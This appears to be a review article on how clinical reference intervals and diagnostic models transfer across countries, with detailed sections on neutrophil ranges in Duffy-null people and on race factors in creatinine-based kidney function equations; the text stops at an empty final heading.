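# Clinical reference values and diagnostic models across countries: where they differ, how they fail and what local validation has found

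## How reference values and diagnostic models are made and tested

Clinical reference values are the numbers doctors judge a patient's results against, such as the normal range printed beside a blood count or the glucose level that counts as diabetes. Diagnostic models are formulas or trained programs that turn several results, or an image, into a probability of disease. Gounden and Moodley (2025) point out in *What's in a number* that many laboratories around the world use reference values that come largely from American and European populations. Those values suit some tests and populations better than others.

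A healthy adult with 1,500 neutrophils, the white blood cells that attack bacteria, per microlitre of blood would have a normal result in Nairobi but a low one in England. Omuse, Maina and colleagues (2018), in *Complete blood count reference intervals from a healthy adult urban population*, found that the middle 95% of healthy Kenyan adults had between 1,050 and 4,080. The adult range starts at 1,800 in Gloucestershire Hospitals' *Haematology reference ranges* and at 1,700 in HSL's *Haematology reference ranges at Royal Free Hospital RRL*, which covers a London hospital, so a count of 1,750 would be low in Gloucestershire but normal at the London hospital.

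### Making and borrowing a reference interval

A reference interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of results from a chosen group of healthy people. Laboratories used to call it the normal range. Timbrell (2024) criticizes that name in *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry* because patients and doctors can take "normal" to mean free of disease. The standard protocol is guideline EP28 of the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI). A committee under Gary Horowitz wrote the current edition, *Defining, Establishing, and Verifying Reference Intervals in the Clinical Laboratory* (2010), and CLSI reaffirmed it without changes in 2020.

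The guideline recommends testing at least 120 healthy people. In the simplest version, the laboratory sorts their results and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as its limits. With 120 people, 114 results fall inside the limits and three fall beyond each end, so each limit depends on a few extreme results. In *Multinational assessment of absolute neutrophil counts and white blood cell counts*, Hibbs, Chipare and colleagues (2025) calculated a neutrophil interval from 122 Namibian blood donors with the Duffy-null type. This common inherited red-cell type lowers the neutrophil count without raising the risk of infection. Their lower limit was 820, with a 95% confidence interval of 550 to 1,290.

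The reference interval is set so that one healthy person in 20 falls outside it. Doctors usually order tests in panels, which makes at least one result outside the interval more likely. Timbrell notes that a healthy person who takes ten independent tests has only about a 60% chance of having every result within its interval.

Reference limits can change substantially depending on who counts as healthy. Omuse and colleagues recruited 596 volunteers from Kenyan colleges, churches, workplaces and shopping malls. They excluded pregnant women, heavy drinkers, people with a body mass index above 35 and most people taking regular medicine for a chronic disease, and ended up with blood counts from 528 people. They then applied a second filter, which repeatedly dropped anyone with two or more abnormal results among eleven related tests, because such a person might have an illness without symptoms.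 That filter alone raised the lower haemoglobin limit for women from 10.6 to 12.0 grams per decilitre, so a woman at 11 would be classed as normal without the filter and low with it.

Most laboratories cannot afford a study like this, so they use an interval established elsewhere. Under CLSI's guide, a laboratory can test 20 healthy local people and adopt the interval if no more than two of their results fall outside it. The original study must have included at least 120 people, and the two populations should be "substantially similar". The guide also allows a subjective assessment instead of the test.

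A check on 20 people will usually detect a large mismatch but often miss a moderate one. By the binomial formula, a borrowed interval that wrongly flags 10% of healthy local people, twice the intended share, still passes about two times in three. The mismatch for neutrophils in Africa is larger. Karita, Ketter and colleagues (2009), in *CLSI-Derived Hematology and Biochemistry Reference Intervals for Healthy Adults*, tested 2,105 healthy adults in Rwanda, Uganda, Kenya and Zambia, and 28.7% of them had neutrophil counts outside the American interval of 1,800 to 7,700. An interval that far off would pass only about one time in 20, so laboratories that ran the check would usually catch the problem. But according to *Determination of reference intervals for common chemistry and immunoassay tests*, many laboratories in sub-Saharan Africa adopt the interval supplied by the manufacturer of their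 reagents or equipment without verifying it.

### Thresholds, equations, scores and trained models

A reference interval describes healthy people but does not show at what value harm begins. To decide when to act, clinicians use a decision threshold, which comes from studies of what later happened to patients or from expert consensus. Gounden and Moodley give the history of the glucose threshold for diabetes. In 1979 an American expert group based its criteria on three fairly small studies. The researchers gave glucose tolerance tests to people without diabetic eye disease and followed them for three to eight years to see who developed it. In 1997 a panel of the American Diabetes Association lowered the fasting threshold from 7.8 to 7.0 millimoles per litre. The association and the World Health Organization still disagree about whether the upper limit of normal fasting glucose is 5.6 or 6.1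 millimoles per litre.

This distinction matters when a standard is used in another country. If a silent disease is common in a population, a reference interval built from apparently healthy people there will include some values caused by the disease as normal. The second filter in the Kenyan study was meant to prevent this. A threshold based on harm avoids this problem but assumes that harm begins at the same value everywhere.

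Other standards calculate something new from a patient's results. An estimating equation uses an easily measured quantity to estimate one that is hard to measure. Laboratories, for example, estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, because measuring the speed directly means injecting a marker and tracking it. A risk score turns a patient's characteristics into the probability of an event within a stated time. EuroSCORE gives a heart-surgery patient's risk of dying in hospital. A trained diagnostic model also calculates a result from patient data, using weights that a computer has learned from many labelled examples, often images. The boundary between a score and a trained model is loose, since developers fit both to past patients, but doctors can usually follow how a score's formula reaches its result, which is rarely possible with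 a neural network.

### How researchers measure performance

Developers normally begin with internal validation, which tests a model on patients from the population used to build it. External validation tests the model on patients from a different place or time.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks people with the condition above people without it. Researchers report it as the AUROC, or C-statistic, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

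Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match what happens. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 10% risk, about ten in a hundred have the event. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, as happened with EuroSCORE. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its record over 317,292 heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, at the start of the period, 4.1% of patients died and the score predicted 5.6%. By 2011 deaths had fallen to 2.8% while the average prediction had risen to 7.6%. The C-statistic, which measures how well a model ranks patients, did not reveal this problem because it showed no steady decline, staying between 0.79 and 0.85.

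Calibration errors change treatment. If doctors offer a biopsy to every man whose estimated risk of serious prostate cancer is at least 10%, a model that overestimates risk leads to many unnecessary biopsies. Even so, researchers report discrimination more often than calibration, according to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024).

Once a clinic picks a cut-off and sorts people into positive and negative, other measures apply. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Lowering the cut-off flags more people of both kinds, so sensitivity goes up and specificity comes down. A patient with a positive result wants to know something else, the positive predictive value (PPV): of all the people the test flags, how many have the condition? That depends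 on how common the condition is. With sensitivity $Se$, specificity $Sp$ and prevalence $\pi$,

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{Se \times \pi}{Se \times \pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi)}$$

Imagine a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 10,000 people who take it in each of two places.

| | 2% prevalence | 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 2,000 |
| Cases the test flags | 180 | 1,800 |
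| Cases the test misses | 20 | 200 |
| Healthy people the test flags | 980 | 800 |
| Positive predictive value | 15.5% | 69.2% |

With the same test, roughly three in ten positive results are false at 20% prevalence, compared with about five in six at 2%. A clinic with few specialists might manage the follow-up in one setting but not the other.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the test is used in a new setting. However, according to *Vision-Based Facial Analysis for Screening and Symptom Estimation of Mental Health Conditions*, which includes a similar calculation, both can change with the kind of patients and the way a clinic collects its data.

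### Why a tool fails in a new place

**Patients differ between settings** in how often they have the disease, how severe it is, how old they are and what other illnesses they have. Together these make up the case mix. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of several ovarian cancer models at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, against 10% elsewhere, and every model discriminated better at the specialist centres. Similar patients are also harder to rank by risk than varied ones. For 104 cardiovascular models, the median C-statistic was 0.76 in the data used to build them and 0.64 in outside data. Adjusting for patient characteristics raised the outside figure to 0.68, so about a third of the loss came from the outside patients being more alike.

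Calibration usually suffers more than discrimination. Researchers tested one model of death from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients across 16 countries. Its pooled C-statistic was a respectable 0.77, but only 65 patients died for every 100 deaths it predicted. The variation was more worrying, because the plausible range in a new setting ran from 23 to 189 deaths for every 100 predicted. A hospital adopting the model could not know beforehand whether it would predict about four times as many deaths as occurred or about half as many.

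**Measurements vary with the equipment and the clinician.** Two analysers can give different results for the same blood. Timbrell cites a comparison of tests for ferritin, a protein that stores iron, in which two manufacturers' results differed by 31% to 57% at the levels where doctors make decisions. In a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as taking hormonal therapy ranged from none to about 20%, depending on the clinician, and a follow-up survey found that the clinicians disagreed about what hormonal therapy meant. Van Calster and colleagues note that a model built on rough measurements can perform worse when a hospital uses precise ones.

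An image model can even learn to recognize the equipment instead of the disease. One network for detecting hip fractures on X-rays had a C-statistic of 0.78. This fell to 0.67 when researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, and to 0.52, barely better than chance, when they also matched the scanner model and the urgency of the order. Much of the network's apparent accuracy had come from differences in which patients were scanned on which machine. Missing tests also cause problems. If the new hospital does not run a test that the model requires, someone has to estimate the result, and the developer's rules for doing so may not come with the model.

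**The marker has a different relation to the disease.** A result can mislead even when the analyser counts correctly. A low neutrophil count can be a sign of failing bone marrow or a warning of infection. Hibbs and colleagues explain that people with the Duffy-null type have fewer neutrophils in the bloodstream but a normal number in the body as a whole, normal marrow and a normal response to infection. Experiments in mice suggest that the missing cells have moved to the spleen. A better analyser would not help, because a low count does not indicate the same things in these people as it does in others.

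Models can become less accurate over time, just as they can when used in a new place. American veterans' hospitals built models of kidney injury from 2003 admissions, and by 2012 the models were increasingly overestimating the risk, though their C-statistics stayed near 0.75. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no validation is permanent, and that a hospital should test a model locally before using it and keep monitoring it afterwards.

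### What a hospital can do about it

A hospital can reasonably use a tool from elsewhere unchanged if a local test supports it, but doing so without any local test is risky.

A hospital can **change the threshold**, the score at which the model flags a patient, until sensitivity or specificity suits local needs. To do this, it needs only the model's output for a set of local patients whose true condition it knows. Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022) point out in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings* that the hospital doesn't need the original data or access to the model's inner workings.

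**Recalibration** adjusts a model's predicted probabilities to local event rates while keeping the weights of the predictors. It would suit EuroSCORE, which ranked patients well but overstated their risk on average. Neither a new threshold nor ordinary recalibration changes the order in which a model ranks patients, so neither can fix a poor ranking.

Another option is to **retrain** the model on local patients, either from scratch or by transfer learning, which continues training an existing model on a smaller local dataset. Retraining can correct how the model ranks patients, and it worked best of the methods Yang and colleagues tried for adapting a COVID-19 model at four British hospital trusts. It also requires the most resources, namely local data, computing skill and, for transfer learning, the existing model's weights.

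A new local study is to a reference interval what retraining is to a model. Splitting the interval by sex or any other trait requires another 120 people for each group. Some laboratories avoid recruiting by calculating intervals from the thousands of patient results they already hold, using statistical methods meant to remove results from sick people. This is far cheaper, but some of those results may remain in the data.

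### Country, ethnicity, race and ancestry

Researchers building a local standard must first decide who belongs to the population, and studies define it by country, ethnicity, race or genetic ancestry. Country means where the patient lives or where the laboratory is, and countries differ in diet, infections, equipment and health systems. Hibbs and colleagues define ethnicity as shared cultural traits, history, language and customs, and race as a political category for shared identity in post-colonial societies. Genetic ancestry is a person's biological descent, which DNA can partly reveal.

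Country can be too coarse a grouping. The study by Karita and colleagues included three Kenyan clinics, two in Nairobi at 1,680 metres and one in Kilifi at 10 metres. The researchers left men at both Nairobi clinics out of the pooled interval for haematocrit (the share of the blood that red cells take up) because their values were so high. Altitude probably accounts for some of this, since the body makes more red cells in thin air.

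Race is a poor proxy for the Duffy-null type. Hibbs and colleagues found that 35.8% of the people who identified as Black in an American biobank did not have it, so a laboratory that assigned neutrophil intervals by race would have given them the wrong one. Racial categories also differ between countries. Blood donors in Namibia identified as White, Black or Coloured, while UK Biobank, a British research database, offered categories such as Asian, Chinese and Black African/Caribbean. All 169 Duffy-null donors in the Saudi part of the study identified as Saudi Arabs, so a rule that reserved the lower interval for Black patients would have missed them all.

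## Neutrophil counts and the Duffy-null genotype

Neutrophils form in the bone marrow, travel in the blood and move into tissue to kill bacteria. A blood count measures only those in the bloodstream. Doctors call a low count neutropenia, commonly defined as fewer than 1,500 neutrophils per microlitre. A count below 500 usually means a high risk of infection, which can be fatal, so doctors may respond to a low result by stopping a drug or ordering a bone marrow biopsy.

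In people with the Duffy-null genotype, a low neutrophil count usually does not carry that risk. Murtough, Stellakis and colleagues (2026) explain the genetics in *ACKR1/Duffy‐null genotype testing for clozapine*. The ACKR1 gene encodes the Duffy protein, which sits on red blood cells and binds some of the chemical signals that guide white cells around the body. The Duffy-null variant changes one DNA letter in the switch that turns the gene on in developing red cells. Someone who inherits the variant from both parents has no Duffy protein on their red cells, although their other tissues still make it. A single copy of the variant does not cause a low count.

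The malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax* uses the Duffy protein to enter red cells, so the Duffy-null variant gives partial protection and became common where the parasite spread. Hibbs and colleagues put the share of Duffy-null people at 80–100% in West Africa, over half in parts of the Middle East, and under 1% among people of European, South Asian or East Asian ancestry.

The evidence that the missing neutrophils have moved out of the blood comes mainly from mice. Mice without the Duffy protein on their red cells made altered neutrophils that left the bloodstream more readily. Murtough and colleagues are cautious about applying this to people, and write only that the total number of neutrophils across blood and tissue "may be normal".

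The evidence that the low count is harmless is firmer because it comes from patients. In *Characterization of the phenotypic consequences of the Duffy-null genotype*, Hysong, Shuey and colleagues (2025) looked for links between the genotype and more than 1,400 conditions in three American biobanks, which join DNA to medical records. Only the link with white cell counts held up across the biobanks. *The Duffy-null phenotype in Saudi Arabia* (Madkhali, 2026) describes a study of 115 children under investigation for neutropenia. Forty-nine had the Duffy-null kind, and 29 of those had counts below 500, yet infections were no more frequent among them over a median of two and a half years.

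### Ranges from African laboratories

Researchers in Africa measured the lower counts well before most laboratories took them into account. The British and North American rows below are the reference values that Hibbs and colleagues use for comparison.

| Population | Neutrophils per microlitre |
|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | 939–4,252 |
| Uganda | 900–3,900 |
| Kenya (Nairobi) | 1,050–4,080 |
| UK | 2,000–7,000 |
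| North America | 2,500–7,000 |

The Zimbabwean figures come from *Adult Hematology and Clinical Chemistry Laboratory Reference Ranges in a Zimbabwean Population* (Samaneka, Mandozana and colleagues, 2016), a study of 769 healthy adults from randomly chosen areas of two cities and a rural district. The laboratory's lower limit at the time was 2,000. The median count for men was 1,998, so about half of the healthy men had neutropenia by that limit.

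Eller, Eller and colleagues (2008) calculated the Ugandan range in *Reference Intervals in Healthy Adult Ugandan Blood Donors* after difficulty recruiting for an HIV vaccine trial in Kampala. The trial screened 223 volunteers to enrol 31, and turned away 69 because their blood counts fell outside limits from American sources. Of those 69, 57 would have qualified under local ranges. Screening the extra people cost about $27,000 and probably added a month to recruitment.

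Of the people excluded, 24 had low neutrophils alone, 27 had high eosinophils (white cells that increase with allergies and parasites) and nine had both. Local ranges would have admitted most people in each group, but there is less reason to admit those with high eosinophils. The low neutrophil counts were probably due mostly to a harmless inherited trait, while the high eosinophil counts were probably caused by parasites, which a doctor could treat. A local range that includes those high counts makes a common infection look normal.

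Karita and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale in their four-country study of healthy adults. They applied the table that the Division of AIDS (DAIDS), part of the US National Institutes of Health, used to grade side effects in trials. By its criteria, 744 volunteers (35.3%) had at least one "adverse event", although none had received a drug or vaccine. Neutrophil counts were low in 201 people, seven of them at grade 3 out of 4, and 314 people had high levels of bilirubin, a waste product from old red cells. In its *Table for Grading the Severity of Adult and Pediatric Adverse Events* (2009), DAIDS told trial staff to follow the table's ranges even when a local laboratory's normal values overlapped with grade 1.

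Newer ranges from Kilifi, on the Kenyan coast, differ from those elsewhere in several tests besides neutrophils. Downs, Orindi and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing laboratory reference ranges for haematological and biochemical blood parameters*, used results from 2,338 healthy adults and 2,054 children enrolled in six clinical trials. Their haemoglobin range for women was 9.5 to 14.2 grams per decilitre, compared with the 12.0 to 16.5 that Omuse and colleagues found in Nairobi.

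That gap in haemoglobin is harder to interpret than differences in neutrophil counts, and the Duffy gene does not explain it. In Nairobi, the altitude and the researchers' exclusion of people with hidden disease both raise the lower limit. On the coast, malaria, worms and iron deficiency may have lowered the values of people who felt well.

### Duffy-null people on four continents

None of this showed whether Duffy-null people have similar neutrophil counts everywhere. Before 2025, the only published neutrophil interval for them came from 120 Black patients in Boston, so it might have been wrong for people elsewhere with different diets, infections or other genes. Hibbs and colleagues investigated this in a study published in *Blood* in January 2026.

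The study used four groups of healthy people who had tested Duffy-null: blood donors in Namibia, Saudi Arabia and the UK, and the Boston patients. It also included Duffy-null participants from two biobanks, 5,575 from UK Biobank and 1,563 from the Mass General Brigham hospitals in the United States. The paper gives a total of 8,018 people, but the groups in its main table add up to 8,037.

| | Namibia | Saudi Arabia | UK | USA |
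|---|---|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 122 | 169 | 488 | 120 |
| Duffy-null interval | 820–6,370 | 1,140–5,290 | 1,185–5,462 | 1,210–5,390 |
| Local laboratory's lower limit | 2,000 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 1,920 |
| Share below the local limit | 27.9% | 50.9% | 26.0% | 21.7% |
| Share below 1,500 | 13.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 9.2% |

The Saudi figure stands out because the hospital in Jazan, in the south-west of the country, had the highest lower limit of the four. The Saudi donors' median count was 2,480, almost the same as the Namibian median of 2,470. With a common cut-off of 1,500, the Saudi share falls to 9.5%, close to the British and American figures. Much of the variation in how often healthy people were wrongly labelled therefore came from differences in the laboratories' lower limits.

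The researchers found no significant difference in neutrophil counts between the four groups, and pooling the groups gave an interval of 1,205 to 5,422. This supports a shared range but does not prove that one range fits everywhere. Three of the groups had only 120 to 170 people, so the study could have missed moderate differences at the lower limit. The Saudi interval may not suit women, because 98.8% of the Saudi donors were male and women had higher counts than men in both biobanks.

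Barouqa, Ashfaq and colleagues (2026), in *Establishing Reference Intervals for White Blood Cell and Absolute Neutrophil Counts*, searched six years of hospital records in Mobile, Alabama, and found 122 Duffy-null adults with no condition or medicine that would affect the count. Their interval was 1,010 to 4,340. The lower limit is close to Boston's, but the median was 1,450, about half the Boston median of 2,820. All the patients had undergone red-cell typing at a hospital, and doctors may have ordered it for some because their counts were already low, which could explain part of the gap. Until someone explains the difference, laboratories have another good reason to check the pooled interval on their own Duffy-null patients before adopting it.

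### Grouping by race, country or genotype

The biobanks were large enough to test whether neutrophil counts still differ by race once genotype is taken into account. In UK Biobank, Duffy-null participants had about 1,410 fewer neutrophils per microlitre than other participants, after adjustment for age and sex. Among Duffy-null participants, the counts of Black and non-Black people differed by about 50 per microlitre (95% confidence interval −20 to 130). The American biobank also showed no significant difference, but its estimate was much less precise and was compatible with a gap of up to 430.

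An earlier UK Biobank analysis, *The Duffy-null genotype and risk of infection* (Legge, Christensen and colleagues, 2020), compared people with and without the genotype within each ethnic group. It found that the genotype lowered the neutrophil count by 1,610 in Black participants and by 1,720 in participants of other ethnicities. So a Duffy-null person who identifies as White or Arab needs the lower reference range just as much as one who identifies as Black.

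A range for Black patients would leave out the 12.1% of Duffy-null people in UK Biobank and 16.7% in the American biobank who did not identify as Black. It could also harm the roughly one-third of Black Americans who are not Duffy-null. In those patients, a count of 1,300 could be an early sign of disease or a reaction to a drug, but the laboratory would report it as normal.

Country is a better basis than race for setting neutrophil ranges where nearly everyone has the same Duffy genotype, as in much of West Africa, but it is a poor one in Saudi Arabia. Madkhali compiled surveys of blood donors there and found that the Duffy-null share varied from 26.7% in a northern province to 78.3% in Jazan. A single national range would be too high for many people in Jazan and too low for most people in the north. Even a provincial range would combine two groups with different normal counts.

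The African ranges have the same problem. They suit the Duffy-null majority, but a count of 1,100 is within the Kenyan range and would be very low for a Kenyan who is not Duffy-null. Black UK Biobank participants without the genotype averaged 4,430. Hibbs and colleagues recommend that every laboratory have two intervals, one for Duffy-null people and one for everyone else.

### How the 20-person check can miss the problem

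A laboratory that borrows an interval can test it on 20 healthy local people and adopt it if no more than two fall outside. This check works poorly when the interval is wrong for only a minority. Suppose that a fifth of a community is Duffy-null and that 26% of them fall outside the borrowed interval, as in the British group, compared with the intended 5% of everyone else. The share of the whole community outside the interval is

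$$0.2 \times 0.26 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.092$$

The chance that two or fewer of 20 randomly chosen people fall outside is then

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.092^{k}\, 0.908^{20-k} \approx 0.145 + 0.294 + 0.283 = 0.72$$

The interval passes about 72% of the time, although it mislabels one in four Duffy-null people. An interval that was right for everybody would pass 92% of the time, so the laboratory learns very little from a pass. The sample is too small and too mixed. It would contain about four Duffy-null people, and about one of them would have a result outside the limits.

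If the laboratory instead tested 20 Duffy-null people, the same interval would pass only about 8% of the time. The laboratory can therefore use the check to detect the error, but only if it knows the Duffy status of the people it recruits.

### Trials and drug doses

Cancer treatments often lower neutrophil counts, so trials set a minimum count for joining and further limits below which the dose is reduced. The American Society of Hematology's *Duffy Status Assessment In Clinical Trials* cites a review of late-stage trials in five cancers from 2021 to 2023. In 76.5% of the trials, the minimum count for joining was above 1,200, which would exclude some healthy Duffy-null people. In 53.5%, the dose-change rules applied to counts within the healthy Duffy-null range.

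The Duffy-null genotype can have a large effect on treatment. In a trial of the breast cancer drug palbociclib, 72% of Duffy-null women had a neutrophil count below 1,000 at some point, compared with 23% of the others. Doctors reduced the dose for 55% of the Duffy-null women and 8% of the others. The Duffy-null women had no more fevers with neutropenia, which suggests that many of the reductions were unnecessary, although the lower doses may have prevented some infections.

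Among Black children taking mercaptopurine for leukaemia, those with the Duffy-null genotype received a lower dose intensity than the others (0.83 against 0.94). Duffy-null patients taking azathioprine for autoimmune disease are also more likely than other patients to stop the drug because of concern about their blood counts, even after adjustment for race.

In 2026 researchers examined records from 35 American patients taking azathioprine and 91 taking methotrexate, another drug that suppresses the immune system. *Neutrophil count reference range for Duffy-null patients proposed*, in the laboratory magazine CLN, reports that under the usual thresholds, Duffy-null patients had 7.5 times the odds of an abnormal count on azathioprine and 4.4 times the odds on methotrexate. When the researchers used thresholds adjusted for Duffy status, they found no significant difference for either drug.

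The groups were small and the confidence interval for azathioprine ran from 1.6 to 34, so the study cannot show that the difference disappears entirely. Duffy-null patients on methotrexate also had a small but statistically significant reduction in their counts. Doctors still need to watch these patients for side effects, using a lower normal level as the baseline.

Some trials have lowered their neutrophil thresholds for Duffy-null patients. One myeloma trial now pauses the drug lenalidomide at a count of 750 instead of 1,000, and a kidney transplant trial admits these patients with a count above 1,200 instead of requiring 1,800. The new thresholds are partly guesswork because researchers still need to find the count at which infection becomes more likely in Duffy-null people, as Hibbs and colleagues point out.

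### The cost of testing

Any hospital laboratory that checks blood groups before transfusions can probably also test for the Duffy protein. According to the American Society of Hematology, the US government pays $12.70 for the test. Each person needs it only once. Whether a health system should test everybody depends mainly on how common the genotype is.

In the community from the worked example, testing 1,000 people would cost $12,700 and find 200 who are Duffy-null. Testing only those with low counts would cost about $900 and find 52 Duffy-null people among about 72 tested. This assumes that 5% of people who aren't Duffy-null have counts outside the interval, and that half of those counts are low. Saiz Sierra, Ferrando Núñez and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Duffy phenotyping reveals high prevalence of Duffy-null genotype among neutropenic patients*, tested only people with low counts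 at a hospital in Girona, Spain.

Testing for the Duffy-null genotype only after a low neutrophil count is too late for some patients. British patients who take clozapine, the most effective drug for schizophrenia that has not responded to other treatments, must stop it if their count falls below 1,500. After two such results on consecutive days, they are added to a national register of people who should not restart it. The limit is 1,000 for patients with a confirmed Duffy-null diagnosis, but at one large London service that diagnosis took an average of 8.8 years. Many Duffy-null patients start treatment with a normal count and fall below the limit later. In one study, this happened to 33% of them over six months, compared with 6% of other patients.

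Murtough and colleagues therefore recommend testing everyone who starts clozapine, whatever their ethnicity. They estimate that the genetic test costs £60 to £169 and that about 3.85% of the British population is Duffy-null. At that rate, finding one Duffy-null patient takes 26 tests and costs £1,560 to £4,390. They also estimate that clozapine saves the health service £3,783 to £6,864 per patient each year, so the first-year effect of testing all new patients could range from a net cost of £46,000 to a net saving of £403,000.

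Even the lower estimate is on the high side, because it counts a full year's saving for every Duffy-null patient found, although some would have stayed on clozapine without the test. The case for testing is stronger for patients already on the register, where the estimated saving is £91,000 to £309,000, because the genotype is more common among them and they have already had to stop the drug.

Regulators can also lower the limit for everyone. The US Food and Drug Administration did this in 2015, making its neutrophil limit for stopping clozapine 500 cells per microlitre lower than the British one. According to a modelling study that Murtough and colleagues cite, the American rules would substantially reduce the number of British patients who stop the drug. Lowering the limit for everyone requires no genetic test, but it also lets patients who are not Duffy-null continue with lower counts.

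Where almost everyone is Duffy-null, a good local range would correct most of the errors, and testing each patient adds little. In mixed populations such as those of Saudi Arabia, Britain and the United States, a local range cannot replace the test. Barouqa and colleagues suggest that laboratories print the Duffy-null range beside the usual one, so that a doctor who sees a low count in a healthy patient knows to ask for the test.

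## Kidney function equations in Africa and Asia

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys filter each minute. Doctors measure it in millilitres per minute per 1.73 square metres of body surface area. A healthy young adult usually has a GFR of about 90 to 110, and a GFR that stays below 60 for more than three months means chronic kidney disease. Doctors also use GFR to set the doses of drugs that the kidneys remove from the body.

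To measure GFR, a nurse injects a marker such as iohexol, an X-ray dye, and takes several blood samples over about four hours. The faster the marker disappears, the higher the GFR. Few clinics can offer this, so most rely on creatinine. Muscles release it at a fairly steady rate and the kidneys remove it, so its level in the blood settles where the two balance:

$$\text{creatinine in blood} \approx \frac{\text{creatinine production}}{\text{GFR}}$$

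Someone who makes a quarter less creatinine than average and has lost a quarter of their kidney function will have a normal creatinine level, so the laboratory will miss the loss.

Creatinine production depends mainly on muscle, but meat and exercise also raise the blood level. *Estimating glomerular filtration rate in African populations* (Fabian, 2023) lists several causes of low production that are common in many African countries, including poor growth in childhood, a low-protein diet, and wasting from tuberculosis or HIV. The kidneys also secrete some creatinine into the urine. The antibiotic trimethoprim blocks this secretion, so a patient's blood creatinine rises even though the kidneys filter as well as before.

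*Clinical factors associated with biased estimation of glomerular filtration rate* (Lahens, Vidal-Petiot and colleagues, 2026) compared estimated with measured GFR in 3,838 patients at a Paris hospital. Being underweight raised creatinine-based estimates by 13% to 15%, and cirrhosis, which causes muscle loss, raised them by 19% to 20%. In patients with several such conditions, the error could exceed 50%.

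### Three equations and one patient

To build an equation, researchers measure GFR in thousands of people and fit a formula that predicts it from creatinine, age and sex. Age and sex partly stand in for muscle, since women and older people tend to have less of it. The most widely used formulas come from an American group, the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI). Its 2009 equation for men, with creatinine ($Cr$) in milligrams per decilitre, is

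$$141 \times \min\!\left(\tfrac{Cr}{0.9},1\right)^{-0.411} \times \max\!\left(\tfrac{Cr}{0.9},1\right)^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{\text{age}}$$

The result is multiplied by 1.159 if the patient is Black. For women, the constants 141, 0.9 and −0.411 become 144, 0.7 and −0.329. In men, the two powers make the estimate fall slowly as creatinine rises towards 0.9 and steeply above it.

The 2021 version has no race factor. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in clinical practice*, a Brazilian consensus statement, sets out both versions, and for men the newer one is

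$$142 \times \min\!\left(\tfrac{Cr}{0.9},1\right)^{-0.302} \times \max\!\left(\tfrac{Cr}{0.9},1\right)^{-1.200} \times 0.9938^{\text{age}}$$

For women, 0.7 replaces 0.9, −0.241 replaces −0.302, and the result goes up by 1.2%.

The European Kidney Function Consortium (EKFC) took a different approach. Its equation first divides the patient's creatinine by $Q$, the median level in healthy people of the same sex and population. *Performance of the 2021 Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate CKD-EPI Refit* (2025) gives the formula for adults over 40 whose creatinine is at or above that median:

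$$107.3 \times \left(\tfrac{Cr}{Q}\right)^{-1.132} \times 0.990^{\,\text{age}-40}$$

The exponent is −0.322 when creatinine is below the median, and the last term applies only after the age of 40. A healthy 30-year-old with the median creatinine gets an estimate of 107.3, close to the median measured GFR of young European kidney donors. $Q$ is 0.90 for White European men and 0.70 for White European women. A laboratory elsewhere can use its own population's median as $Q$ without refitting the rest of the equation.

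For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.2, the 2009 equation gives an estimated GFR of about 70, which is 141 × 0.706 × 0.704. The 0.706 is the creatinine term, calculated by dividing 1.2 by 0.9 to get 1.33 and raising that to the power −1.209. The 0.704 is the age term.

| Equation | Estimated GFR |
|---|---|
| CKD-EPI 2009 | 70 |
| CKD-EPI 2009 with race factor | 81 |
| CKD-EPI 2021 | 74 |
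| EKFC, White European median | 70 |

### How race entered the equations and left them

The race factor dates from 1999, when American researchers published an equation from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study. Among the 1,628 participants, the 197 who identified as Black had higher creatinine than others with the same measured GFR. The researchers attributed the difference to greater muscle mass and multiplied the estimate by 1.18 for Black patients.

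Fabian looked up the three studies cited as evidence that muscle mass explains the difference in creatinine between Black and White people. One compared body fat in Black and White children. Another used potassium in the body as a stand-in for muscle and included 47 Black adults. The third dealt with creatine kinase, which is an enzyme, not creatinine. The difference appeared again in the larger 2009 data, which included 2,969 Black participants, but a 2008 study of patients with kidney failure had already found that muscle could not fully explain it.

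Multiplying Black patients' estimates by 1.159 moves all those with unadjusted values between 52 and 60 out of the range for chronic kidney disease. Critics argued that this delayed referral to specialists and access to transplants. In 2021 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended immediately replacing the race-adjusted equation with the new CKD-EPI equation, and lung specialists have since removed race from their equations.

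Delanaye, Vidal-Petiot and colleagues (2022) explain in *Performance of creatinine-based equations to estimate glomerular filtration rate* that the developers of the 2021 equation weighted the data so that the errors for Black and non-Black Americans were about the same size. As a result, the equation slightly underestimates GFR in Black Americans and slightly overestimates it in everyone else.

By then the race factor had spread to Africa, because international guidelines recommended the American equations worldwide. Fabian, Kalyesubula and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement of kidney function in Malawi, South Africa, and Uganda*, reviewed African kidney studies from 2008 to 2018 and found that 39 of the 94 that used the 2009 equation had included the race factor. There was little reason to expect the factor to work in Africa. *Performance of glomerular filtration rate estimation equations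 in Congolese healthy adults* (2018) points out that it came largely from African Americans with a GFR below 60. Fabian and colleagues also compared creatinine levels in six African countries with those in England, and found them lower in Africa for both sexes at every age. A factor meant to correct for high creatinine would push those people's estimates in the wrong direction.

### Measured kidney function in Malawi, South Africa and Uganda

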